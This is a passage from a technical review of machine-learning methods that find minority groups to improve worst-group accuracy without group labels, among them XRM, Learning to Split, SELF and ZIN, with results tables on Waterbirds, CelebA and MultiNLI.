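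On MultiNLI, a BERT model scored 79.4% on the test part of a random split but only 27.8% on the test part of the learned split, worse than guessing among three labels. Most sentence pairs with a negation were contradictions in the learned split's training part, but most had one of the other two labels in its test part. The search also worked on Tox21, a set of chemical compounds. The Splitter put 58% of the compounds active at the androgen receptor in the training part, but only 17% of those also active in a separate assay called ATAD5. Neither the Splitter nor the Predictor was given the results of that assay.

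Bao and Barzilay argue against just taking the errors from one random split, because those errors may break the constraints and give no information about minority examples in the part used for training. The Splitter is a trained model, so it can also sort examples that resemble the errors.

Group DRO, trained with the learned split in place of the spurious attribute, reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 72.1% on MultiNLI without any group labels, compared with 64.8%, 41.1% and 60.4% for ERM. However, the Waterbirds search was easier because it also used the validation images, whose balanced backgrounds raised the minority's share from 5% to 14%.

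### Holding every example out once

In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) get a held-out prediction for every training example from a single run. Their method, *cross-risk minimisation* (XRM), randomly splits the training data into two halves and trains one network on each, so every example is new to one of the networks.

The networks don't train on the original labels throughout. At each step, XRM replaces an example's label with the class predicted by the network that hasn't trained on it, with probability

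(p − 1/K)·K/(K − 1)

where p is the probability that network gives to its predicted class and K is the number of classes. With two classes this is 2p − 1, so a 50% prediction never changes a label and a 90% prediction does so 80% of the time. If the prediction already matches the label, nothing changes.

Suppose network A trains on a photograph of a gull in a forest, and network B, which doesn't, gives a 90% probability that it shows a landbird. A will then usually train on the photograph with the label "landbird". Fitting that label doesn't require A to learn about gulls or memorise the photograph, so A relies more on the background. This makes A more confident that the forest gulls in B's half are landbirds, which flips their labels too. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". On Waterbirds, almost all the flipped labels belonged to the two minority groups, and their number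 levelled off as training went on, so training didn't have to stop at a particular moment.

After training, XRM flags an example if either network's prediction differs from the example's *original* label. (The short program in the paper's appendix overwrites the labels and seems to compare the final predictions with the overwritten ones, which would miss most of the examples whose labels were flipped.) The flag splits each class into two groups, and a new network is trained on these groups with group DRO.

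Pezeshki and colleagues ran XRM on Waterbirds in 10 minutes, while Learning to Split took them about 20 hours on the same GPU. This is partly because, for the image datasets, they trained only the layer on top of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-50.

XRM assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core one. Pezeshki and colleagues built two sets of coloured digits, one with shape as the core feature and the other with colour. The two sets are indistinguishable in training, so no method could identify the core feature from the training data alone. XRM followed by group DRO scored 71% when shape was the core feature, compared with 37% for ERM, but 57% when colour was, compared with 85% for ERM.

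### Shifting a new network's scores

Held-out predictions can also correct a new network's training without sorting the examples into groups. Bayat and colleagues, whose theorem describes how memorisation and a spurious feature combine, propose *memorisation-aware training* (MAT). It minimises the average over the training examples of

−log [softmax(f(xᵢ) + log p_ho(· | xᵢ))] at the correct label yᵢ

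Here f(xᵢ) is the new network's list of class scores, and p_ho contains the held-out class probabilities from a pair of XRM networks trained beforehand.

With two classes, the shift adds log(p_ho(waterbird)/p_ho(landbird)) to the difference between the waterbird and landbird scores. Suppose the held-out predictions depend only on the background. The Waterbirds training counts then give a p_ho(waterbird) of 1.6% on land and 85% on water, so the shifts are −4.1 and +1.7. To reach a 90% probability of "waterbird", the new network's own waterbird score must exceed its landbird score by about 6.3 for a gull in a forest, but by only 0.4 for a gull at sea. The shift already includes what the background reveals about the label, so the network gains little by learning it again and has to use the bird.

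This works only if the held-out probabilities match how often each label really occurs. XRM networks are likely to be overconfident because they trained on altered labels, so Bayat and colleagues calibrate their predictions:

p_ho(y | x) = Σₖ p(y | k)·q(k | x)

where q(k | x) is the raw held-out probability of class k, and p(y | k) is the proportion of examples predicted as k whose true label is y. If the networks were certain that every forest picture shows a landbird, calibration would bring this down to 98%. The method adds one setting, a temperature that controls how sharp the raw probabilities are.

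A fixed shift has the same weakness as example weights. In the linear theory, its effect disappears if training goes on long enough. In practice, MAT uses early stopping based on worst-group accuracy on a validation set.

### Is an intervention necessary?

Qiu and colleagues argue that an ERM network can reveal the minority without any intervention, whereas XRM is designed to make its networks worse. Pezeshki and colleagues justify weakening the networks by noting that ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is about 62%. Two ordinary networks would therefore classify roughly half of the held-out minority images correctly, and those images would be grouped with the majority. They conclude that the spurious correlation would be spread evenly over the inferred groups, making it hard for group DRO to remove.

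In the worked example for AFR, the background matched the bird in half of the misclassified images and in 96% of the correctly classified ones. But almost three quarters of the minority images were classified correctly, which matters for methods that assign every example to a group. Group DRO would treat a gull in a forest as an ordinary waterbird if the first network had classified it correctly. AFR is less affected because it only needs to balance the groups' total weights.

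So an ordinary network may well be good enough for reweighting but not for labelling every example. The results fit this reading, though they don't prove it. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and "validation" means that the method used group labels on the validation set to choose its settings:

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
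| AFR | Validation | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% | 78.6% |
| XRM, then group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| MAT | None | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% | 79.8% |
| MAT | Validation | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% | 81.8% |
| Group DRO, true groups | Training and validation | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 80.5% |

AFR, which has the advantage of group-labelled validation data, is slightly ahead of XRM on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. XRM's higher average comes from the other two datasets. The comparison on CivilComments is doubtful because the ERM baseline that Pezeshki and colleagues trained scored 67.2%, about ten points higher than the baseline in AFR's results.

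The seven-point difference on CelebA is harder to dismiss. AFR's weights could not balance the groups there, a limit that doesn't apply to XRM because it changes the predictions themselves. But better groups may not explain the whole difference. AFR's last layer reached only 86% even when the true groups determined the weights, while XRM is followed by training a whole new network.

Pezeshki and colleagues also tested XRM without the held-out predictions and without the flipped labels, and found that it needed both. Its groups are still worse than the true ones for some purposes. When they discarded examples to equalise the groups, instead of using group DRO, XRM's groups gave 77.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 87.1% for the true groups, and 44.6% on CivilComments, compared with 71.1%.

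### Where two models disagree

A network's predictions can change a lot between an early stage of training and convergence, and measuring the change doesn't require a label. LaBonte and colleagues use this in *selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF), which works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM and keep a copy from early in training.
2. Run both versions on held-out data, and pick the n examples on which their predictions differ most.
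3. Obtain class labels for those n examples only.
4. Adjust the converged network's last layer on them, with the classes balanced.

SELF measures disagreement with the KL divergence, Σₖ fₖ·log(fₖ/gₖ), where fₖ and gₖ are the probabilities that the converged and early versions give to class k. If the converged network gives "waterbird" 95% and the early one gives it 20%, the divergence is 1.34. If the early one gives it 90%, the divergence is 0.02. Another version of SELF compares the network with itself after randomly switching off some of its last-layer inputs (dropout), so it needs no early copy.

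LaBonte and colleagues needed labels for less than 3% of the held-out data, in some cases for only 20 examples. They compared several ways of choosing the examples, by worst-group accuracy:

| Examples chosen | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments (four groups) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Highest loss, converged network | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
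| Highest loss, early network | 92.2% | 80.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Disagreement under dropout | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Disagreement with early network | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

Selecting examples by disagreement with the early network is the most consistent method, but its advantage over random selection is uncertain. On Waterbirds, the held-out backgrounds are balanced, so almost any selection works. On CivilComments, random selection did slightly better. The clearest gain was on MultiNLI, but selecting by loss gained more there, and scores varied by several points between runs.

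Choosing examples by loss did badly on CivilComments, and LaBonte and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, worst-group accuracy on that dataset falls during training, so an early network's mistakes are a poor guide to the final network's mistakes. Disagreement doesn't depend on which of the two networks relies more on the spurious feature, and for a simple linear model they prove that it is higher on minority examples either way. Second, the examples with the highest loss may be too difficult to learn from. On MultiNLI, the adjusted last layer sometimes failed to fit any of them, although worst-group accuracy still rose.

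### Predictions that change under blur

All these methods need data that a network hasn't trained on, or an earlier copy of the network. In August 2026, Kumar proposed a test that needs neither. It blurs each image that a converged network was trained on and flags those whose predicted class changes. The blur covers 21 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width, which removes fine detail but leaves the colours and rough layout.

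Kumar's reasoning is that a network classifies majority images by a shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", that survives blurring. It fits minority images through details peculiar to each one, which blurring destroys. On Waterbirds, the test flagged these shares of each training group:

| Group | Training images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
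| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

Of the 462 flagged images, 169 belonged to the minority, for a precision of 36.6% and a recall of 70.4%. JTT's error set was more precise but included fewer minority images.

The flag and the label again define four groups. Kumar trained a new network, sampling all four groups equally often, and worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with sampling by the true groups. The flagged groups also contain many majority images, so equal sampling raises the minority's share of the training examples from 5% to only about 22%, whereas using the true groups would raise it to 50%. A fairly modest change in balance therefore produced most of the possible gain.

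A changed prediction doesn't prove that the network memorised the image. Blurring can hide a small bird while leaving the forest behind it recognisable, so a network that had learned to recognise gulls might also change its prediction. The flag would still be useful, since it would pick out images whose background points to the wrong class. But the method would then depend on the spurious feature being coarser than the core feature. It might fail if the shortcut were a small mark on an X-ray, and text would need a different kind of disturbance.

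The evidence so far comes from one dataset and one random seed. Kumar did not vary the amount of blur or run competing methods under the same conditions. He has only preliminary results suggesting that the signal is weaker before convergence.

### Comparing datasets and sorting by difficulty

A spurious correlation often changes in strength from one dataset to another, while the relation between a gull's shape and the label "waterbird" does not. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, use this difference to train a classifier for the spurious attribute itself. If s is that classifier's guess, they maximise

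I(y; s) + γ·KL(P_train(y | s) ‖ P_comparison(y | s))

The first term is the mutual information between guess and label in the training data, though in practice they use an ordinary cross-entropy loss instead. The second term rewards guesses that relate to the label differently in a second dataset. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the pictures with water backgrounds show waterbirds, but in the validation set only 22% do. A guess based on the background therefore scores well on both terms, while a guess based on the bird scores well only on the first.

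The method, called GIC, needs no group labels, and the second dataset doesn't need class labels either. But the second dataset must have different group proportions from the training set. A random split of the same data would have nearly the same ones, so the second term would be close to zero. Han and Zou suggest using a sample of unlabelled test data or an uneven resample of the training set.

Like JTT, two methods from 2026 use the difficulty of training examples, but they do so within the main training run. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) trains a network for one round, then divides each class into an "easy" branch for the examples the network classified correctly and a "hard" branch for the rest. The network then learns to predict the branch as well as the class, and further rounds can divide the branches again. Unlike JTT's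 error set, the branches remain in the final model, so it predicts which kind of example each input is as well as its class.

After the first division, the hard branches contained 82.2% of the landbirds on water, 74.4% of the waterbirds on land and 73.3% of the blond men. Without group labels, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. The first round must leave enough minority images misclassified, so the method still depends on a network that hasn't fitted all its training data. Garg and colleagues accept that the method would fail if the minority's features were easy to learn.

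Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, first train a network in the standard way for a period, then compare each example's features with the average features of each class. They subtract the example's similarity to the other class's average from its similarity to its own class's average, and split the training data at the median of this difference. They then continue training with penalties that discourage the network from treating the two halves differently.

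They report that examples that go against the shortcut make up 68% of the low half and 1% of the high half. These figures can't come from the standard Waterbirds training set, where the minority is 5% of the data, so even a perfect method could reach only 10% in the low half.

ProME's worst-group accuracy is 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments, but the method also fits a new last layer on group-labelled validation data, as DFR does. DFR alone gets 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. In one controlled comparison, taking the split from the network being trained instead of a fixed reference network raised worst-group accuracy from 69.0% to 78.9%. Refitting the last layer removed this benefit, with the two versions then scoring 90.3% and 90.6%.

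### Choosing settings without group labels

A method that infers groups still depends on group labels if it needs them to choose its settings. When JTT's settings are chosen without group labels, Bao and Barzilay list its worst-group accuracy as only 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, no better than ERM.

They also point out that anyone with a group-labelled validation set has a simple alternative, which is to train a classifier on it to recognise the spurious attribute. Their classifier identified the background in Waterbirds with 94.8% accuracy and gender in CelebA with 97.7%. Group DRO with these predicted groups reached 88.2% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. AFR does better only on Waterbirds, but it can work with far fewer labelled images.

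XRM picks the settings with the most flipped labels at the end of training. On Waterbirds, this count was closely related to the final model's worst-group accuracy. The count can mislead, because a network that is bad at the task also makes many held-out mistakes. Pezeshki and colleagues exclude settings under which the network misclassifies a whole class. XRM can then flag validation examples the same way it flags training examples, which provides groups for tuning the final model. Learning to Split also applies its Splitter to the validation set.

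Ghaznavi and colleagues show that this can also work with an unmodified ERM network. Their method, EVaLS, uses a chosen number of high-loss and low-loss examples. To choose these numbers, they split another part of the validation set into two subsets in which the ERM network's predictions relate to the labels as differently as possible, then split each subset by label. They pick the setting with the highest accuracy on the worst of these parts. The parts are far from pure groups, but a minority's share of its class differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between the two subsets, which was enough to rank the settings usefully.

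The table compares the methods with AFR. The last column covers both fitting a model and choosing its settings.

| Method | Signal | Data used for the signal | Change to standard training | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFR | Low probability of the correct label | Held-out fifth of the training data | None before the last layer is refitted | Validation set, for settings |
| EVaLS | High and low loss | Half of the validation set | None before the last layer is refitted | None |
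| SELF | Disagreement between two versions of a network | Half of the validation set | None, apart from saving an early copy | Validation set, for settings |
| Learning to Split | Errors across the hardest split | All training data, repeatedly re-split | Many early-stopped runs, then group DRO | None |
| XRM | Mistakes of two networks trained on opposite halves | All training data | Flipped labels, then group DRO | None |
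| MAT | Held-out probabilities from XRM | All training data | Flipped labels, then shifted scores | None, or validation set for settings |
| Perturbation sensitivity | Prediction changes under blur | All training data, after convergence | None at first, then a new network with balanced sampling | None |
| GIC | Correlation that differs between datasets | Training data and a second dataset | Extra classifier for the spurious attribute, then a method that uses groups | None to infer the groups |
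| Easy and hard branches | Training errors | All training data | New branches after each round | None |
| ProME | Similarity to class averages | All training data, after a first period of training | Penalties for differences between the two halves | Validation set, for the last layer and settings |

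## When held-out error points at the wrong examples

A network that relies on the background can give a held-out image of a gull in a forest a low waterbird probability. It can also give an image's recorded label a low probability because the label is wrong or a branch hides the bird, and these causes can't be distinguished from the probability alone. Even when reliance on the background causes the errors, the smallest group may account for too few of them to get much weight.

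### Blond men and blond women

The last problem explains AFR's weak result on CelebA, where it reached 82.0% accuracy on the worst group, against 86% when the true groups determined the weights. Blond men have the lowest accuracy and blond women the second lowest, so AFR upweights both. Qiu and colleagues report 14 times as many blond women as blond men, but their counts, 22,880 and 1,387, give a ratio of 16.5. The lower figure seems to come from rounded percentages.

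For blond men to outnumber blond women among the errors, their error rate would have to be more than 16.5 times as high. In the ERM network of Liu and colleagues, the two rates were 52.8% and 10.9%, a ratio of less than five. At those rates, a 20% split would have about 146 misclassified blond men and 499 misclassified blond women. Suppose, as in the Waterbirds example, that every p is either 0 or 1. AFR's weights would then be:

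| γ | Blond men | Blond women | Other women | Other men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 47.1% | 25.9% | 24.1% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 52.7% | 22.4% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 15.7% | 60.5% | 17.6% | 6.2% |
| Very large | 18.7% | 63.6% | 15.7% | 2.1% |

No value of γ gives blond men a quarter of the weight. Raising γ also takes weight away from non-blond men and women, and Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy fell on both groups at γ = 4.

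Real probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so another formula might do better if the network were more confident in its mistakes about blond men. But the weighting function that Qiu and colleagues learned from the true groups couldn't balance those groups either. This suggests that the prediction and the label contain too little information, though one failed search doesn't prove that no formula exists. Correct-N-Contrast, which did better on CelebA, also uses the first model's features.

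### Wrong class labels

Suppose someone has mislabelled a landbird on land as a waterbird. An ordinary network classifies the image as a landbird, so it gives the recorded label a probability near zero, and AFR gives the image close to the largest possible weight. Most mislabelled images will be from the majority groups because most images are.

In the Waterbirds example, the network misclassified about 26 of the 959 images in the split, and 13 of those were minority images. If 10% of the split's labels were flipped at random and the network stayed the same, about 116 images would count as errors, and only 12 of them would be correctly labelled minority images. Of the 82 images labelled "waterbird" that the network classified as landbirds, 72 would be mislabelled landbirds. With γ = 4.4, mislabelled images would have about 80% of the total weight.

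Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, point out that two lines of research make opposite assumptions about loss. Methods for noisy labels treat low-loss examples as more reliable, while methods for minorities upweight high-loss examples. They found that having 10% of labels wrong was enough to impair the loss-based methods on Waterbirds and CelebA. They also cite an estimate that up to 40% of the labels in real, human-annotated image datasets can be wrong.

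Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, measured how much wrong labels harm methods that retrain only the last layer. They took features from a network trained on correct labels, flipped some of the labels in half of the validation set, and retrained the last layer on that half. They used the other half, with its correct labels, to choose the settings.

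They tested two methods that rely on errors. One is a version of SELF that selects the misclassified examples with the highest loss, balances the classes, and adjusts the last layer on those examples alone. The other, RAD, trains a linear classifier with a strong penalty on the absolute values of its weights, so that it relies on few features. It then upweights the examples this classifier gets wrong and trains a second linear classifier on all the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy by the share of wrong labels:

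| Dataset | Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Waterbirds | RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| Waterbirds | RAD after label cleaning | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | Entropy-based method | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | SELF | 83.5% | 60.5% | 60.0% | 60.7% |
| CelebA | RAD | 83.9% | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
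| CelebA | RAD after label cleaning | 83.9% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 79.5% |
| CelebA | Entropy-based method | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

SELF's 7.6% on Waterbirds is far worse than guessing. It trains only on images whose labels differ from the network's predictions, and once most of those labels are wrong, the last layer learns to give wrong answers. RAD also trains on the images it classified correctly, which probably explains its slower decline on Waterbirds. AFR, which the comparison doesn't include, might also decline more slowly than SELF, because it keeps some weight on every example and its penalty holds the new layer close to the old one.

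The label cleaning in the table gives each example the majority label of the k examples whose features are most similar to its own. Correct labels usually outnumber random errors among these neighbours, because a trained network places most examples of a class close together. One round of voting corrected most of the random errors. Noisier labels need a larger k.

Voting could also relabel a gull in a forest as a landbird if its features place it among landbirds. Stromberg and colleagues saw a related problem with coloured digits, where some clusters seemed to lie closer to the other class and a smaller k worked better. Waterbirds is a poor test of this risk because its validation backgrounds are balanced, but the cleaning also worked on CelebA, whose validation data are heavily skewed.

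Oh and colleagues replace the loss with the entropy of the prediction, −Σ pₖ·log pₖ, which doesn't depend on the label. If a network gives one of two classes a probability of 99% for a picture of a gull at sea, the entropy is 0.06 whether the label is right or wrong. If it gives each class a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69. For a linear model with binary features, Oh and colleagues proved that the examples with the highest entropy tend to be those on which the spurious features mislead, and that wrong labels are no more common among them than in the data as a whole. Wrong labels are more common among examples with a high loss.

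However, a network that is 99% sure a forest gull is a landbird also has an entropy of only 0.06. Converged networks are often this overconfident, so Oh and colleagues have to train their first model with a penalty on overconfidence and a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. AFR was meant to avoid this kind of intervention. When no labels were wrong, their method scored ten points lower than SELF on Waterbirds.

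Real annotation errors are messier than randomly flipped labels. In *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022) looked for them in two text datasets, MultiNLI and FEVER. FEVER is a collection of claims to check against evidence. They flagged examples whose features were unusually far from their class average, then checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged examples by hand. On FEVER, they found 24 annotation errors among the flagged examples and 1 among the unflagged. On MultiNLI, they found 10 and 4.

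They then removed the flagged examples from JTT's error set. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.5% to 77.3%. On FEVER it barely changed, from 50.5% to 50.2%, though average accuracy rose slightly. Most of the flagged examples they checked had correct labels, so this filter must remove more than mislabeled examples.

### Wrong group labels

Errors in the group labels are a problem for methods that train on those labels, but they leave AFR's weights unchanged. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, worked out how quickly such errors undo the balancing. (The paper later appeared as *For Robust Worst-Group Accuracy, Ignore Group Annotations*.) Suppose the two classes are equally common, each of the two minority groups has a share π of the data, and annotators get the spurious attribute wrong with probability p. The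 share of examples labelled as belonging to one of those groups is then

(1 − p)·π + p·(1/2 − π)

If each minority group makes up π = 2.5% of the data and p = 5% of group labels are wrong, 4.75% of examples are labelled as belonging to each minority group, and only half of those labels are correct. If we then discard examples until the labelled groups are equal in size, each real minority group ends up with about 13% of the data instead of 25%. With p = 10%, each ends up with about 8%.

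They proved that, for groups of the same shape and unlimited data, worst-group accuracy falls smoothly as p rises, reaching ERM's level when p is 50%. In their experiments on CelebA and MultiNLI, RAD, which ignores group labels, overtook the methods that use them by the time 10% of the attributes were wrong. On Waterbirds, wrong attributes made little difference because the backgrounds in the held-out data were already balanced. So it can be better to rely on a model's errors than on group labels when the group labels are unreliable but the class labels are good.

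### Too few minority examples, or none

A 20% split of Waterbirds holds only about 11 waterbirds on land. At the accuracy assumed in the Waterbirds example, the network would misclassify at most one of them in about 18% of random splits. At 90% accuracy, it would misclassify none of them in about a third of splits, although a network that accurate also needs less correction.

Balancing the classes doesn't depend on the errors, so it is a useful fallback. In experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, a last layer refitted with balanced classes reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy on average, compared with 76% without balancing, though the balanced Waterbirds validation set helped.

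Other ways of finding groups also work poorly when the minority is tiny. Delzer and Bender tested several correction methods with the true group labels and again with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. SpRAy worked poorly when features were complex and when the imbalance was severe.

If the training set has no minority examples, no held-out split of it will have any either. Held-out accuracy would then look excellent, and the few errors would be majority images that are difficult for some other reason. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) argues that methods without group labels implicitly assume that every combination of label and attribute appears in training. When a combination is missing, somebody has to collect new data. The existing features may still be good enough, as they were when Kirichenko and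 colleagues trained on Waterbirds images whose backgrounds always matched the bird.

### Difficult examples and several shortcuts

On MultiNLI, most held-out errors come from the difficulty of the task rather than from negation. In other datasets, it can be hard to tell whether a spurious feature is behind the errors. Pezeshki and colleagues ran XRM on CIFAR-10, which has no group labels. The held-out images that the networks classified correctly were typical, such as planes in blue skies and deer on green landscapes, while the misclassified images were less typical. They conclude that background colour is a spurious feature. That is plausible, but an atypical photograph may also show its subject from an odd angle, and someone has to look at the images to find out which explanation fits.

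Errors are harder to interpret when there are several spurious features. Suppose the Waterbirds photographs also had a watermark that matched the label 95% of the time, independently of the background, and that the network relied mainly on the background. Most of its held-out errors would be images with a misleading background, but the watermark would still match the label in about 95% of them. Upweighting these errors would make the background less useful and leave the watermark as useful as before, so the new last layer might rely on the watermark instead.

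Only 0.25% of the images would have both a misleading background and a misleading watermark, or about 12 in the whole training set and two or three in a 20% split. The number of groups would also double to eight, and Qiu and colleagues warn that more groups require more group labels for choosing the settings. On CivilComments, they merged all the religions into one attribute for this purpose because the results were more stable.

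### Choosing the settings

AFR fits its model without group labels, but Qiu and colleagues still chose γ, λ and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. Liu and colleagues showed how much such labels matter for other methods. They tuned each method once for worst-group accuracy and once for average accuracy, and then compared worst-group accuracy on the test set:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
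|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

Every method tuned for average accuracy did worse than the ERM baseline (72.6% and 47.2%), although that baseline was tuned for worst-group accuracy. Tuning for average accuracy usually led to weaker regularisation and longer training, which gives JTT a less useful error set.

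AFR avoids this problem because its first stage is supposed to fit all its training data. Qiu and colleagues also ran the second stage with fixed settings and no group labels. With γ = 2, worst-group accuracy was 76.2% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. With γ = 4, it was 84.4% and 72.1%. Both values beat ERM on both datasets, but each is eight or nine points worse than the other on one of them.

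About five group-labelled images were nearly enough to tune AFR on Waterbirds, but this result may not carry over to a new dataset. The search covered γ from 4 to 20 on Waterbirds, 1 to 3 on CelebA and 100 to 100,000 on MultiNLI. These ranges don't overlap, so some knowledge of each dataset went into choosing them. Someone with a new dataset and five labelled images wouldn't know which range to search.

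XRM chooses its settings by counting flipped labels instead of using group labels, but this still relies on an assumption about which feature is spurious.

### Why the data can't say which feature is spurious

Some such assumption is unavoidable. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show this with two features, which we can think of as the shape and the colour of a handwritten digit. Each feature suggests one of two labels, and the data look like this:

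| Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Share of data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time. Two different processes could have produced these numbers:

- Shape determines the label, except that 25% of labels are flipped at random. Colour is then added to match the label, 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. Shape is the core feature.
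- Colour determines the label, except that 15% of labels are flipped. Shape is then chosen to match the label, 80% of the time in one half of the data and 70% in the other. Colour is the core feature.

Once the two halves are mixed, the datasets are identical. Any algorithm that sees only inputs and labels must treat them the same way, so it can't rely on the core feature alone in both.

Lin and colleagues built both versions from MNIST digits and tested on images where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. They included two methods that use a division of the training data. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is given the two halves and looks for features that support the same classifier in each. EIIL infers a division from an ERM model's predictions.

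| Method | Knows the two halves | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Core feature only | – | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Only IRM did well on both. EIIL did well when shape was the core feature and very badly when colour was. Pezeshki and colleagues later found the same pattern for XRM.

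A network trained on either version would rely mostly on colour, so its held-out errors would mostly be the 15% of images whose colour contradicts the label. Upweighting these images is right if shape is the core feature, because they are then minority examples, but harmful if colour is the core feature, because they are then mislabelled. The difficulty with wrong labels is therefore partly a case of this more general problem, which a better formula for the weights can't solve.

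Lin and colleagues' main theorem generalizes the example. Whenever data contain spurious features that relate to the label, a different process could have generated the same data in which at least one of those features is core. Looking for a feature that predicts the label perfectly doesn't help, because such a feature can still be spurious, like a stamp that a hospital puts on every scan after a positive diagnosis.

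Error-based methods get around the theorem by assuming that an ordinary or weakened network relies mainly on the spurious feature. The assumption holds on Waterbirds, but on a new dataset it needs support from outside the data, such as knowing that a diagnosis shouldn't depend on which hospital took the scan.

Lin and colleagues propose using other information that often comes with the data, such as the time or place of each example. Their method, ZIN, uses it to divide the data into K environments, and adds this penalty to the training loss:

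λ·Σₖ [Rₖ(shared classifier) − Rₖ(classifier fitted to environment k)]

Here Rₖ is the loss in environment k. The penalty is large if the features support different classifiers in different environments, as colour would if its relation to the label changed from place to place. ZIN searches for the division that makes the penalty largest and for features that keep it small. ZIN can succeed only if the extra information is related to the changes in the spurious feature.

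Qiu and colleagues give two reasons why AFR's results don't contradict the theorem. AFR uses group labels to choose its settings, and it only reweights features that ERM has already learned. The first reason is convincing, but the second is less so, because a last layer that can use both shape and colour still has to weight one more heavily, and the theorem applies to that choice too.
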